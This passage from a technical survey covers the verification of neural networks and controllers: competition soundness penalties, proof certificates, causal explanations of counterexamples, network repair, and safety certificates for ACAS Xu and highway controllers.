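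NeuralSAT's penalties are more worrying because it is one of the leading tools. On a benchmark of text classifiers, it solved 963 of 1,080 instances, but 86 penalties reduced its score there to zero. It received its other eight penalties on SoundnessBench, which contains counterexamples hidden where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN found 45 violations there and PyRAT found 7, so failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence that none exists.

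Tools did not have to supply proofs with their UNSAT answers. Kaulen and colleagues called such a requirement a longer-term goal in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues repeated this in 2026. About 63% of the answers credited to α,β-CROWN therefore had no record an outsider could check. The organisers accepted them because no other tool produced a counterexample.

This matters most when one tool solves far more queries than the others. On a benchmark of 200 queries about vision transformers (image networks with an architecture similar to that of language models), ACT answered UNSAT on all 200 and received full marks. α,β-CROWN solved 123, and none of the remaining tools solved more. ACT finished tenth overall. Its answers may all be correct, but the benchmark could hardly expose wrong ones, because its designers had removed most of the instances with known counterexamples. They warn that it may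 not reveal unsound verifiers. Proof certificates would settle whether ACT's answers are correct.

Certificates would also be valuable for Vibecheck, because its 1,947 UNSAT answers depend largely on code that a language model wrote. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it came second with no penalties.

### From a violating input to a cause

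None of the counterexamples in the competition came with an explanation. A single point doesn't show how far the violation extends, and Afzal, Gupta and Akshay (2025) point out that some counterexamples meet the specification even though a domain expert wouldn't consider them genuine. An explanation would have to identify what made the difference between violating the property and satisfying it. Philosophers and computer scientists define this as actual causation.

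The basic idea, which goes back to David Hume, is that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. This test fails when a backup would have produced B anyway. Suppose that Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's would have broken it, so the test implies that Suzy didn't cause the breakage. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by allowing other facts to change as well, a change called a contingency. Under the contingency that Billy doesn't throw, whether the bottle breaks does depend on whether Suzy throws.

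Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, gives the full definition. It starts from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that determine each variable from others. Let φ be the event to explain, such as "the rule is broken". Some variables X, with actual values x, are a cause of φ if three conditions hold:

- AC1: X = x and φ are both true in the actual case.
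- AC2: There are other variables W, and values x′ and w, such that (a) setting X to x′ and W to w makes φ false, and (b) with X back at x, φ is true even if only some of W take the values w, and even if any of the remaining variables are held at their actual values.
- AC3: No smaller part of X meets condition AC2.

Part (b) ensures that X makes the difference and not the contingency. AC3 keeps irrelevant variables out.

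Causes can also differ in importance. If at least k other variables must change before X becomes decisive, X has a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1). In an election won by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so each has responsibility 1. In an election won by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each has responsibility 1/6.

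The result depends on which variables the model includes. If it has only two, one for each throw, Billy's throw is also a cause under the definition, which seems wrong because his rock never hit the bottle. Adding variables for the order in which the rocks arrive fixes this, but the modeler has to decide to add them.

### Red dots on a hardware trace

Engineers have used this definition on counterexamples for years. When a circuit design breaks a rule, the verifier produces a trace of every signal's value at every clock cycle. Traces can be long, and the engineer who ran the check often didn't design the circuit. *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) treats each signal's value in each cycle as a variable and the rule's failure on the trace as the event to explain. The paper's tool marks the causes as red dots on a diagram of the trace, and it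 became part of RuleBase, IBM's hardware verification platform.

For example, suppose the rule is that a grant must follow every request in the next cycle, and the trace is:

| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Grant | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |

Removing the request in cycle 2 would prevent the failure, and so would adding a grant in cycle 3. Both values are causes with responsibility 1. The other six are not causes, so the tool would mark two dots out of eight. If the trace contained another unanswered request, repairing one failure would still leave the other. Each of the four values involved would then be a cause only under a contingency that repairs the other failure, so its responsibility would be 1/2.

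Computing the exact causes takes too long for an interactive tool, so the RuleBase version makes a single pass over the trace and finds an approximate set. Chockler reports that the approximate set matches the exact one on all but contrived examples. The method uses only the rule and the trace, not the circuit, so it works with any verifier.

The dots show how the rule failed on this trace, but the designer still has to work out what is wrong with the circuit. The dots give the designer somewhere to start, because a signal called "grant" has a meaning and comes from an identifiable part of the design.

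### When every unit contributes

In some ways, a neural network suits this definition better than most systems do, because its equations are fully known and a program can set any unit to any value and recalculate the output. The definition is harder to apply when many units contribute to the same result.

Suppose 100 units each output 1, each could have output 0 instead, and the rule is broken when their sum is 51 or more. The sum is 100, so the rule stays broken if any one unit is switched off. A unit becomes decisive only after 49 others are off, which gives each unit a responsibility of 1/50. All 100 units therefore count as causes, and the same method would mark every one of them with a red dot on the trace.

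Halpern revised the definition in 2015 so that a contingency can only hold other variables at their actual values. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts this version for ReLU networks with true-or-false inputs, because it avoids some spurious causes and is less complex. It would give a worse result in the example, where any group of 50 units would be a cause, because switching off 50 brings the sum below 51 and switching off 49 doesn't. There are about 10²⁹ such groups, and the definition gives no reason to prefer any of them.

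Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which alternative values the model allows. In the toy network from the earlier sections, y is 0 on every permitted input, so if the violation is "y lies between 0 and 0.5", every permitted input violates the rule. Changing the inputs within their ranges cannot remove the violation, so neither input is a cause. Setting the second unit's input to 1 would remove it, because y would then be 1. But the network can never produce that value, since the second unit's input is −2 times a ReLU output and so is never positive. The second unit is therefore a cause with responsibility 1 if the model allows impossible values, but if it allows only values that the network can reach, no input or hidden unit is a cause.

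Allowing any value also has odd consequences in larger networks. If a score is too high, an inactive unit with a small negative weight on that score counts as fully responsible, because raising the unit's output far enough would bring the score down. The unit gets this responsibility even though it contributed nothing to the actual result.

Restricting the analysis to inputs avoids some of these problems, because inputs have meanings and permitted ranges. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) applies a simplified form of actual causation to image classifiers. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) developed this approach into a tool, rex, which treats the network as a black box and computes approximate explanations. They report that rex was the most efficient of the black-box tools they compared and gave the smallest explanations. Explanations of this kind can identify the part of an image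 that mattered, but they don't describe what the network did with it.

### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, face the problem of shared responsibility directly. A wrong decision, they write, "could easily be the collective result of all neurons in the network", and blaming them all is unlikely to help anyone fix it. Their method, CARE, replaces the yes-or-no question of what caused the failure with a ranking:

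1. Check the property with an existing verification method, and stop if it holds.
2. For every hidden unit, estimate its average causal effect on the output.
3. Select the 10% of units with the largest effects.
4. Search for new weights for those units that remove the misbehaviour and preserve the network's accuracy, checking the property again after each attempt.

For a variable x that can be 0 or 1, the average causal effect on y is

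E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)].

E stands for the average, and "do" means that someone sets x to the value from outside and doesn't just observe it.

CARE reduced the rate at which networks violated safety properties to less than 1%. It also reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks, in which a hidden trigger makes a network misclassify any input containing it, from more than 98% to less than 1%. Sun and colleagues' measure of fairness improved by an average of 61.91%.

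These are useful repairs, but a violation rate below 1% is a much weaker result than UNSAT. Sun and colleagues count a network as free of violations if its violation rate is below a chosen threshold, whereas a verifier would return SAT if even one input violates the property. An engineer would still need to run an ordinary verifier on the repaired network.

The list of selected units is also a doubtful explanation. The 10% cut-off is fixed in advance, so in a network the size of ACAS Xu's, CARE would select 30 of the 300 units whether the fault involved 3 units or all of them. Averaging can also miss the units that matter for a particular counterexample. A unit that raises a score by 4 on half of all inputs and lowers it by 4 on the other half has an average effect of zero, yet it may be decisive on the counterexample. A successful repair shows only that changing the selected units is enough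 to remove the fault, and changing a different tenth of the network might have worked just as well.

### Accounts written by a language model

A language model can also describe the failure in words, with the causal analysis left informal, but its account may be fluent and still not match the trace. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) measured this risk on hardware designs in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*. Their system extracts the broken rule, a short slice of the trace and the most relevant signal changes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a brief explanation from them.

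They tested it on eight counterexamples from four designs. Before running the model, they wrote down by hand the cycle in which each rule failed, the signals responsible and the type of fault. They later confirmed these answers in a second, blind pass. An explanation counted as faithful only if it got all three right and made no unsupported claims about signals.

| | Original prompt | Improved prompt | Improved prompt, with hints for two cases |
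|---|---|---|---|
| Right cycle | 4 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Right signals | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Right type of fault | 5 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Explanations with unsupported claims | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faithful overall | 3 of 8 | at least 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Encouragingly, the model never invented a signal. With the original prompt, it sometimes gave the cycle where the signals first diverged instead of the later one where the rule failed, or it gave a vague label such as "timing error". The improved prompt fixed both problems, partly by stating the failing cycle. That is sensible in a tool, but the model no longer had to find the cycle, which was one of the things it was scored on. The two hardest cases needed specially written hints. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often such explanations would mislead an engineer.

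The scoring method may be more useful than the scores. It treats an explanation as a set of claims to compare with the trace. For a neural network, a program could check the claims about the input, the output and which units were active. Claims about the type of fault would be harder to check, because someone has to know the right answer first. Krishnamurthy and colleagues knew it because they had put the faults behind their counterexamples into the designs themselves. Researchers could do the same to a network by altering a few weights. Unlike those faults, however, one that arose in training may not have a known location.

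### Provoking a counterexample on purpose

The planted faults also served to test the rules. A rule that still passes after someone breaks the design may be too weak to be useful. Krishnamurthy and colleagues introduced 20 faults per round, excluded changes that no longer produced a meaningful design, and counted how many of the rest led to a counterexample. If fewer than 85% did, a language model strengthened the rules and the test began again.

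Six of the seven designs reached between 90% and 100%. The seventh, a memory controller, reached only 36.8% because some of the faults changed its timing in ways that had no visible effect within the number of cycles the proof covered. A missing counterexample can therefore mean that the fault was harmless within those cycles rather than that the rule was weak.

Badly written rules are common enough to make the test worthwhile. Chockler quotes engineers at IBM who found that about 20% of specifications for a new hardware design passed trivially on the first run, and that a trivial pass always pointed to a real problem. The same test would work on neural networks, and it would catch the swapped distance limits in the previous section's example. Changing an ACAS Xu network so that it always advised "clear of conflict" should immediately produce a counterexample to property 3. If the verifier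 still returned UNSAT, the engineer would know to check the query.

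## Case studies of neural controllers acting over time

Unlike a classifier's output, a controller's output changes its next input. When ACAS Xu advises a left turn, the aircraft turns, and a second later the network receives a different angle to the intruder. Checking one input against one output therefore isn't enough. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) points out that even a proof of property 3, which requires a turn when the intruder is straight ahead, doesn't show that the two aircraft miss each other. That also depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn command and on whether later advisories reverse it.

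Writing more rules of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) explains that engineers usually can't state in full what a controller network should do, because its only specification is a set of examples. Engineers can instead state the rule for the whole machine, such as "the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other", and verify the network together with a model of how the machine moves.

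### A set the machine never leaves

The state of a machine is the list of numbers that determines what it does next, such as positions and speeds. Its reachable set contains every state it can get to from any of its starting states. The machine is safe if this set contains no unsafe state, but computing the exact set is rarely practical. Engineers can instead look for an inductive invariant, which is a set S of states that meets three conditions:

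- S contains every starting state.
- S contains no unsafe state.
- No step leads from a state in S to a state outside S.

A machine that starts in S therefore stays in S however long it runs. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, call the third condition the most challenging to check, since it involves both the network and the machine's motion. S can also include states that the machine never reaches.

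A barrier function B describes such a set with a formula: B(x) is at most 0 inside the set and positive outside. For a machine whose state x changes continuously at the rate f(x), Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, require that

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state,
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state, and
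- ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

The gradient ∇B(x) points in the direction in which B rises fastest, so the last condition means that the machine always moves back into the set when it reaches the edge.

### A failed certificate for a safe controller

Suppose the state is a single number x. A network reads x and outputs an adjustment a = −1.5x, so the next state is x + a = −0.5x. (Two ReLU units are enough for this: a = 1.5·max(−x, 0) − 1.5·max(x, 0).) The machine starts somewhere in [0, 1], and it is unsafe when |x| is 2 or more. The controller is clearly safe, because every step halves the distance from zero. But not every plausible set proves it:

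| Candidate set | States one step later | Third condition |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.1, 1] | [−0.5, 0.05] | Fails at x = 1, which leads to −0.5 |
| [−0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 0.25] | Holds |
| [−0.5, 1.5] | [−0.75, 0.25] | Fails at x = 1.5, which leads to −0.75 |

The two failures need different fixes. In the first, x = 1 is a starting state, so the machine can reach −0.5, and every valid set must contain −0.5. That state is safe, so an engineer should widen the set and leave the controller alone. In the third row, the machine never reaches 1.5 from its starting states. The engineer can fix this failure by either shrinking the set to [−0.5, 1] or extending it to [−0.75, 1.5].

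To tell such cases apart, an engineer needs a record that includes the failing state, the next state and, if possible, a run from a starting state to the failing state. For a controller, such a run is a counterexample if it ends in an unsafe state.

### Failures caused by over-approximation

The verification tool can also cause a false failure. Reachability tools replace the exact set of states with a simpler shape that contains it, such as a box, and the excess can grow with every step.

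Suppose a tool tracks the ranges of x and the adjustment a separately, ignoring that x determines a. If x starts in [0, 1], then a lies in [−1.5, 0], and the tool computes that x + a lies in [−1.5, 1]. The true range is [−0.5, 0]. At the next step, the tool computes a range of [−1.5, 2.25] for a and [−3, 3.25] for x + a, although the true range of x + a has shrunk to [0, 0.25]. The computed range now includes unsafe states, so the tool can no longer prove the system safe, even though it obviously is.

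Cutting the set into four pieces of width 0.5 lets the same crude arithmetic prove that [−1, 1] is an invariant. For the piece [0.5, 1], for example, a lies in [−1.5, −0.75] and the next state in [−1, 0.25]. But no number of pieces will prove that [−0.5, 1] is an invariant, because the piece containing 1 always gives a range that extends slightly below −0.5. A certificate with some room to spare can be much easier to verify than a tight one, even when both are valid.

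Zhou and Tripakis encountered false failures with real tools. A network steers an object through a two-dimensional maze. The object starts with x between 0.3 and 0.4 and y between 0.6 and 0.7, and must stay within a rectangle while moving to a goal near the rectangle's top right corner. They trained nine networks, each with two layers of 32 to 1,024 units, and tried the same invariant for all nine, a rectangle slightly smaller than the one the object must stay within.

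The method checks one box of states at a time. A network verifier bounds the controller's outputs for the box, and the SMT solver Z3 checks whether every resulting move stays inside the candidate set. If every move leaves the set, the candidate is wrong. If neither is certain, the program halves the box along each dimension and tries again. A successful run produces a list of boxes with output bounds for each, which another program could recheck box by box.

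The candidate passed for eight of the nine networks, each in about three seconds or less. When Z3 handled the network and the motion together, it timed out after an hour on every network with 64 or more units per layer.

Zhou and Tripakis also ran two reachability tools, NNV and JuliaReach, on the maze for a horizon of 50 steps. NNV couldn't prove safety for the networks with 40 and 512 units per layer, and JuliaReach couldn't for those with 512 and 1,024. The invariant shows that all three networks are safe forever, so these failures came from over-approximation.

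The ninth network, with 128 units per layer, shows the opposite. The candidate wasn't an invariant, because the method found a box of states that all leave it in one step. Yet Zhou and Tripakis list no failure of either reachability tool on this network, so both apparently proved it safe for 50 steps. As with [−0.1, 1] in the toy example, the certificate failed without any sign that the controller was unsafe. (Zhou and Tripakis write in an appendix that their tool verified safety in all tested scenarios, which overlooks this case.)

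A yes-or-no answer has another weakness when the machine's motion is partly random: a tool may report a controller as unsafe because of an accident that almost never happens. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead computes an upper limit on the probability of an accident from each small cell of states. (This is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex.) Two assumptions inflate the limit. If the network could choose different actions within a cell, the method assumes the worst of them throughout the cell. It also assumes that each random outcome leads to the worst cell it could reach. A high limit can therefore mean that the state is dangerous or just that the cell is too big.

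### ACAS Xu with the aircraft included

The first proofs about whole collision-avoidance systems used simplified versions. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) introduced two open-source systems inspired by early members of the ACAS X family and used reachability analysis to verify both. Bak and Tran report that the analysis of the horizontal system took 227 hours of processor time, even with the speeds of both aircraft fixed.

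In 2020, Clavière and colleagues analysed the ACAS Xu networks themselves. They assumed that both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at fixed speeds, that the intruder flies straight, and that the controlled aircraft first detects it from 8,000 feet away. They divided the possible starting states into 198,764 cells and followed each for up to 20 seconds. In about 12 days of computing, they proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states.

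For the other 9.7%, the analysis can't tell whether the result reflects an actual collision or just over-approximation. When the intruder approached from the front left or front right, the proofs covered only about 75% of the starting states, compared with 85% to 100% elsewhere. Clavière and colleagues offer this as a form of explanation, since it suggests that the most critical encounters are not the head-on ones. That is useful, and surprising to anyone who knows the system mainly from property 3. But low coverage shows where proofs are difficult, which isn't necessarily where the controller is weak. They also suggest that a monitor could switch to a more robust controller in any encounter without a proof.

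Bak and Tran avoided the ambiguity by working backwards from collisions. They first changed the system to round the state to a grid before running the network. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so a program can run the network on each. Starting from a small set of collision states, their method computes exactly which states could have come one second earlier, and keeps those in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeats this until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system isn't yet active. In the second case, it has found a full path to a collision, which Bak and Tran replay on the original system without rounding.

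They had set out to prove safety under ideal assumptions, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Instead, the method usually found a collision in the original system within a minute. Several of the recorded paths suggest a cause:

- A slow aircraft starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but too late. A longer range might fix this.
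- The aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's line of flight, and the system turns it back into the intruder's path.
- The advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wraps round from −π to π. Bak and Tran call this jump in the input a strong candidate for the root cause.

The last diagnosis would be easy to test by retraining the network with the angle in a form that doesn't jump. None of these causes is visible in a single input and output, because the failure was a series of advisories.

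Random simulation is much worse at finding such cases. In level flight, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were also changing relative altitude, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million contained no collisions.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for a narrower range of conditions, in which the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. They found a collision in the original system at a speed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. The proof applies only to the system with rounding, so an engineer who wanted to rely on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft.

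### A highway controller with a proof that covers any length of trip

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a shared challenge about highway driving, in which a neural network chooses whether a car brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates. They focused on a single lane with another car ahead, and combined a hand-written invariant with an exhaustive check of the network.

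The invariant comes from braking distances. Let x and v be the position and speed of the controlled car, x′ and v′ those of the car ahead, and L the length of a car. Let b be the weakest braking the controlled car can count on, and B the strongest braking of the car ahead. The main condition is

x + v²/(2b) + L < x′ + v′²/(2B).

The condition means that if both cars braked now, they would stop without touching. If the rear car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the front car at 10, and both brake at 5 metres per second squared, they need 40 and 10 metres to stop. Their positions must therefore differ by more than 30 metres plus a car length.

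Prebet and colleagues used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software with continuous motion, to prove that a controller never causes a collision if each of its actions leaves enough room to brake at the next decision. They used a companion method, ModelPlex, to turn this result into a formula that specifies which actions are acceptable in each state. To prove the network safe for a trip of any length, it is then enough to check that it outputs an acceptable action in every state that satisfies the proof's invariant. The formula contains squares of speeds, which most neural network verifiers can't handle, so the team used NCubeV, which can.

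The network failed, and NCubeV listed every violating region, 14,917 in all, rather than just one counterexample. Simulations started from each region's representative input produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have avoided. The number rose to 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop.

There was about one ordinary crash for every 28 regions. In each of the other regions, the network chooses an action outside the proved limits, and whether a crash follows depends on what the other car does next, so these regions are not necessarily false alarms.

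The pattern helped to explain the fault. The training simulator controlled the other cars with a model originally meant for studying traffic jams, in which cars rarely brake hard. The network also learned to expect full braking power, which the specification doesn't promise. Prebet and colleagues tested this diagnosis by training a second, smaller network with frequent emergency stops and with most starting states inside the invariant. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with hard-braking traffic. Then they verified it:

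| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars covered by the check | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Time to list all regions | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Violating regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found in ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found with emergency stops | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The second check covered more cars, so the larger number of crashes doesn't show that retraining made the controller worse. But the result shows that a controller can score perfectly in 1,000 simulated runs and still have thousands of avoidable crashes. The diagnosis was probably right about one fault, but fixing it didn't make the network safe.

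Prebet and colleagues also tested the first network with two safeguards that apply the same formula while the car is driving. A monitor replaces an unacceptable action with braking, and a shield picks the acceptable action that the network ranks highest. They ran 1,000 trips from states inside the invariant, with a car ahead that made emergency stops. Without a safeguard, the car crashed in 996 of them. With either safeguard it never crashed, and its average score on the training objective rose from 5.44 to 16.47. The shield interfered a little less crudely, keeping a constant speed in 6.3% of time steps, while the monitored car never did.

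If a car has a safe fallback, this is a strong reason to add a safeguard rather than search at length for a perfect network. But a safeguard reveals a bad decision only when the car is about to act on it. The list of regions is available before anyone drives, and it is also useful when there is no obvious fallback.

### Certificates that are themselves networks

The highway invariant was possible because people understand braking. For many machines, nobody can write down a suitable set by hand, so researchers train a second network to represent one. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* calls the combination of a proof rule and a trained function that satisfies it a neural proof. The usual training method is a loop:

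1. A learner trains the certificate network on sampled states, with a penalty wherever it breaks one of the conditions.
2. A verifier searches the whole range of states for a violation.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and trains again. If the verifier returns UNSAT, the certificate is valid.

In the toy example, the learner might propose [−0.1, 1], receive x = 1 as a counterexample, and widen the set to [−0.5, 1], which passes the check. The proof depends only on the last check, so the learner doesn't need to be reliable.

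The loop may also never finish. Tuncali and colleagues used an early version to certify a car that follows a path under neural control, fitting a quadratic function to simulated runs and checking it with an SMT solver. Their procedure ends "with no conclusions" if no function fits the data or if the loop reaches its limit on attempts.

This can happen even when the controller is safe, because the learner may be searching the wrong set of functions. Suppose the learner in the toy example could only propose intervals centred on 0.5, the middle of the starting range. To satisfy the third condition, such an interval must extend at least 1.5 on either side, but then it includes x = 2, which is unsafe. The verifier would reject every candidate with a correct counterexample, but no single counterexample would show that the restriction on the intervals was the problem. An engineer with the full list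 of rejected candidates and failing states would have a better chance of noticing the pattern. Simulating the machine from its starting states could then help show whether to suspect the controller or the certificate.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) addresses another reason for slow progress, that isolated counterexamples are poor training data. The usual quick search follows gradients from a few points and can miss violations elsewhere. When it does, the exact verifier starts too early, spends a long time finding a missed violation, and training has to resume for another round. The paper's method instead uses randomised decision trees to map whole regions of violations, and draws training states from all of them. These maps are approximate, but an exact verifier still makes the final check.

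Their certificate is a function V with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, and the certified set contains every state where V is at most 0. There is no fixed set of starting states, so a larger certified set is better. This table gives the share of safe states that the set covers, counting a state as safe if the controller avoids violations for 100 simulated steps:

| Task | State variables | Coverage, isolated points | Coverage, regions | Total time, isolated points | Total time, regions |
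|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Model racing car | 4 | none | 61.6% | over 150 min | 1,729 s |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

On the racing car, the loop with isolated counterexamples never produced a certificate within the time limit, though one existed. Someone who tried only that method might have wrongly concluded that the controller was at fault. The certificates that were found still leave out many safe states, including more than half of the safe states for the cart with a pole. Four of the tasks come from CERSYVE, the benchmark on which PICID gave a false UNSAT, so a proof certificate would be useful for the final check too.

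*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) passes whole sets of states through the network during training, so that training and verification happen together instead of in a loop. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* describes an approach that drops the SMT solver. This approach should scale better, but it gives only a statistical guarantee, based on the training samples.

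### Where the model and the machine differ

A benchmark gives every verifier the same network and query, so it can't reveal that the query misdescribes the system. Prebet and colleagues found such a mismatch before they had verified anything. In the simulator supplied with the challenge, "brake" lowered a target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15. Their proof relied on the written specification, in which braking always slows the car. It therefore didn't apply to the supplied networks, and they had to train new ones.

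In 181 simulations of the second network with ordinary traffic and 40 with emergency stops, the car crashed even when it braked at once, which the proof rules out. This contradiction revealed an error caused by the simulator moving the cars in small jumps. With shorter jumps, the car no longer crashed when it braked at once, but in almost all of these cases it still crashed under the network's control.

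Clement and colleagues proved the racing car's certificate for a simple backup controller that steers towards the middle of the free space. The safety filter lets the main controller drive as long as the next state stays in the certified set, and otherwise switches to the backup. In five simulated runs with random obstacles, the main controller alone crashed every time, the backup alone crashed four times, and the filtered car never crashed. The team also drove a physical one-tenth-scale car past six obstacles on an unfamiliar track.

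A controller with a safety certificate crashed in four runs out of five. The safety theorem applies only if the car starts inside the certified set and the learned model of its motion is exact there. The model assumes a constant width of free space and no steering delay, whereas the simulation had a delay of 0.11 seconds and disturbed measurements. Either the car left the certified set or the model was inaccurate there. The filter also applied the brakes whenever the predicted state fell outside the set, and the theorem doesn't cover that action. Clement and colleagues have shown that the whole arrangement works in a handful of runs, but the certificate alone doesn't account for that result.

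The cases also share features that limit how far they generalize. The controllers read quantities such as distances, angles and speeds directly, and the models have only a few variables. Verifying a controller that drives from camera images would require a model of every image the camera might produce in each state, which is much harder to write. The researchers also assumed that the intruder never turns and that the cars on the highway stay in one lane.

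These limits affect proofs more than counterexamples. A proof that assumes the intruder flies straight doesn't apply if the real intruder can turn, but a collision found under that assumption is still a valid counterexample, because the real intruder can also fly straight. Bak and Tran's examples are therefore conclusive about the networks they tested, which were an early prototype, but they are little evidence about a later version with different training.

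## Explanations computed by a verifier: which inputs forced the output

Bak and Tran's collision paths suggested several causes, but people had to study the paths to find them. A verifier can do some of that work. Given an input that breaks a safety property, it can search for a small part of the input that is enough to force the violation, and prove that it is. Researchers developed the method to explain the labels that classifiers give images, and most experiments still use images, but it also works on a failed safety check.

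### Holding some inputs and freeing the rest

Each number in the input is a feature. Suppose some features are fixed at their actual values and the others can take any value in a stated range. The fixed features are a sufficient explanation if the output keeps a given property for all allowed values of the others. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) defines this for any property of the output. For a classifier, the property is usually that the label stays the same. For a failed safety check, it can be that the output stays unsafe.

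Holding every feature fixed is always sufficient, but it doesn't show which features forced the output, so smaller sets are better. An explanation is minimal if allowing any one of its features to vary makes it insufficient. It is a minimum explanation if no sufficient set has fewer features.

Each test of sufficiency is an ordinary verification query, as Bassan and Katz (2022) describe in *Towards Formal XAI*. The verifier fixes the chosen features, lets the rest vary, and searches for an input whose output lacks the property. The set is sufficient if the result is UNSAT; if it is SAT, the verifier returns an input that shows the set is not sufficient.

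A greedy method, the deletion algorithm, finds a minimal explanation:

1. Start with every feature held.
2. Free one feature and ask the verifier whether the output can now lose the property.
3. If the answer is UNSAT, leave the feature free. If it is SAT, hold the feature again and keep it held.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other features.

The algorithm makes one query per input feature, so it needs 5 for an ACAS Xu network and 784 for a 784-pixel image of a digit. The result is minimal because the algorithm keeps a feature fixed only if the verifier finds that the output could change when that feature is freed. Freeing more features in later steps cannot rule out that change.

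### A certificate for a failed check

Consider a controller with three inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − 0.5·ReLU(x₃).

The output y is unsafe when it is above 0. The verifier has found a violation at (1, 0, 1), where y is 1.5. To explain this violation, the verifier now searches for safe outputs, so SAT means that some values of the free inputs make the output safe, and UNSAT means that none do.

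| Free | Held | Lowest possible y | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 | −0.5 | SAT | Hold x₁ |
| x₂ | x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1 | 0.5 | UNSAT | Leave x₂ free |
| x₂, x₃ | x₁ = 1 | 0.5 | UNSAT | Leave x₃ free |

The explanation is x₁ = 1. That value alone keeps y at 0.5 or more, so the other two inputs could not have prevented the violation. This is the only minimal explanation, because changing x₁ while the other two inputs stay fixed can produce a safe output.

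The sufficiency of x₁ = 1 rests on an UNSAT answer, so it can have a proof certificate. Write f and g for the outputs of the two ReLU units, and let a = f − (2x₁ − x₂), which is never negative. The network's equations then combine to

−2x₁ + x₂ − a + 0.5g + y = 0.

With x₁ = 1, x₂ ≤ 1, g ≤ 1 and a safe output (y ≤ 0), the left side is at most −2 + 1 − 0 + 0.5 + 0 = −0.5. It can't be 0, so no safe output exists. The bound g ≤ 1 comes from x₃ ≤ 1 through a ReLU, so it needs a lemma.

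A violating input needs no certificate, but the claim that part of it forced the violation does, so proof certificates are useful even when a check fails. The record needs a certificate only for the last UNSAT answer, because that answer covers all the features the algorithm freed. Each SAT answer supplies an input that shows why one feature had to stay fixed. In the example, a sceptic can check the full record without trusting the verifier. It consists of the violation, the explanation x₁ = 1, one certificate, and the safe input (0, 0, 1).

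Bassan and Katz ran their queries on Marabou but measured only the size of the explanations and the time taken to compute them. Marabou can produce proof certificates, so adding them should be straightforward for networks it can handle.

### How the range and the order affect the answer

In the example, a free input could take any value from 0 to 1. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, argue that unlimited changes can make explanations too coarse to be useful, and instead let each free feature move by at most a chosen distance ε from its actual value. The choice of ε can change the explanation completely. For the same violation at (1, 0, 1), these are the minimal explanations:

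| ε | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The empty set |
| From 0.5 to just below 0.75 | x₁ = 1, or x₂ = 0 |
| 0.75 or more | x₁ = 1 |

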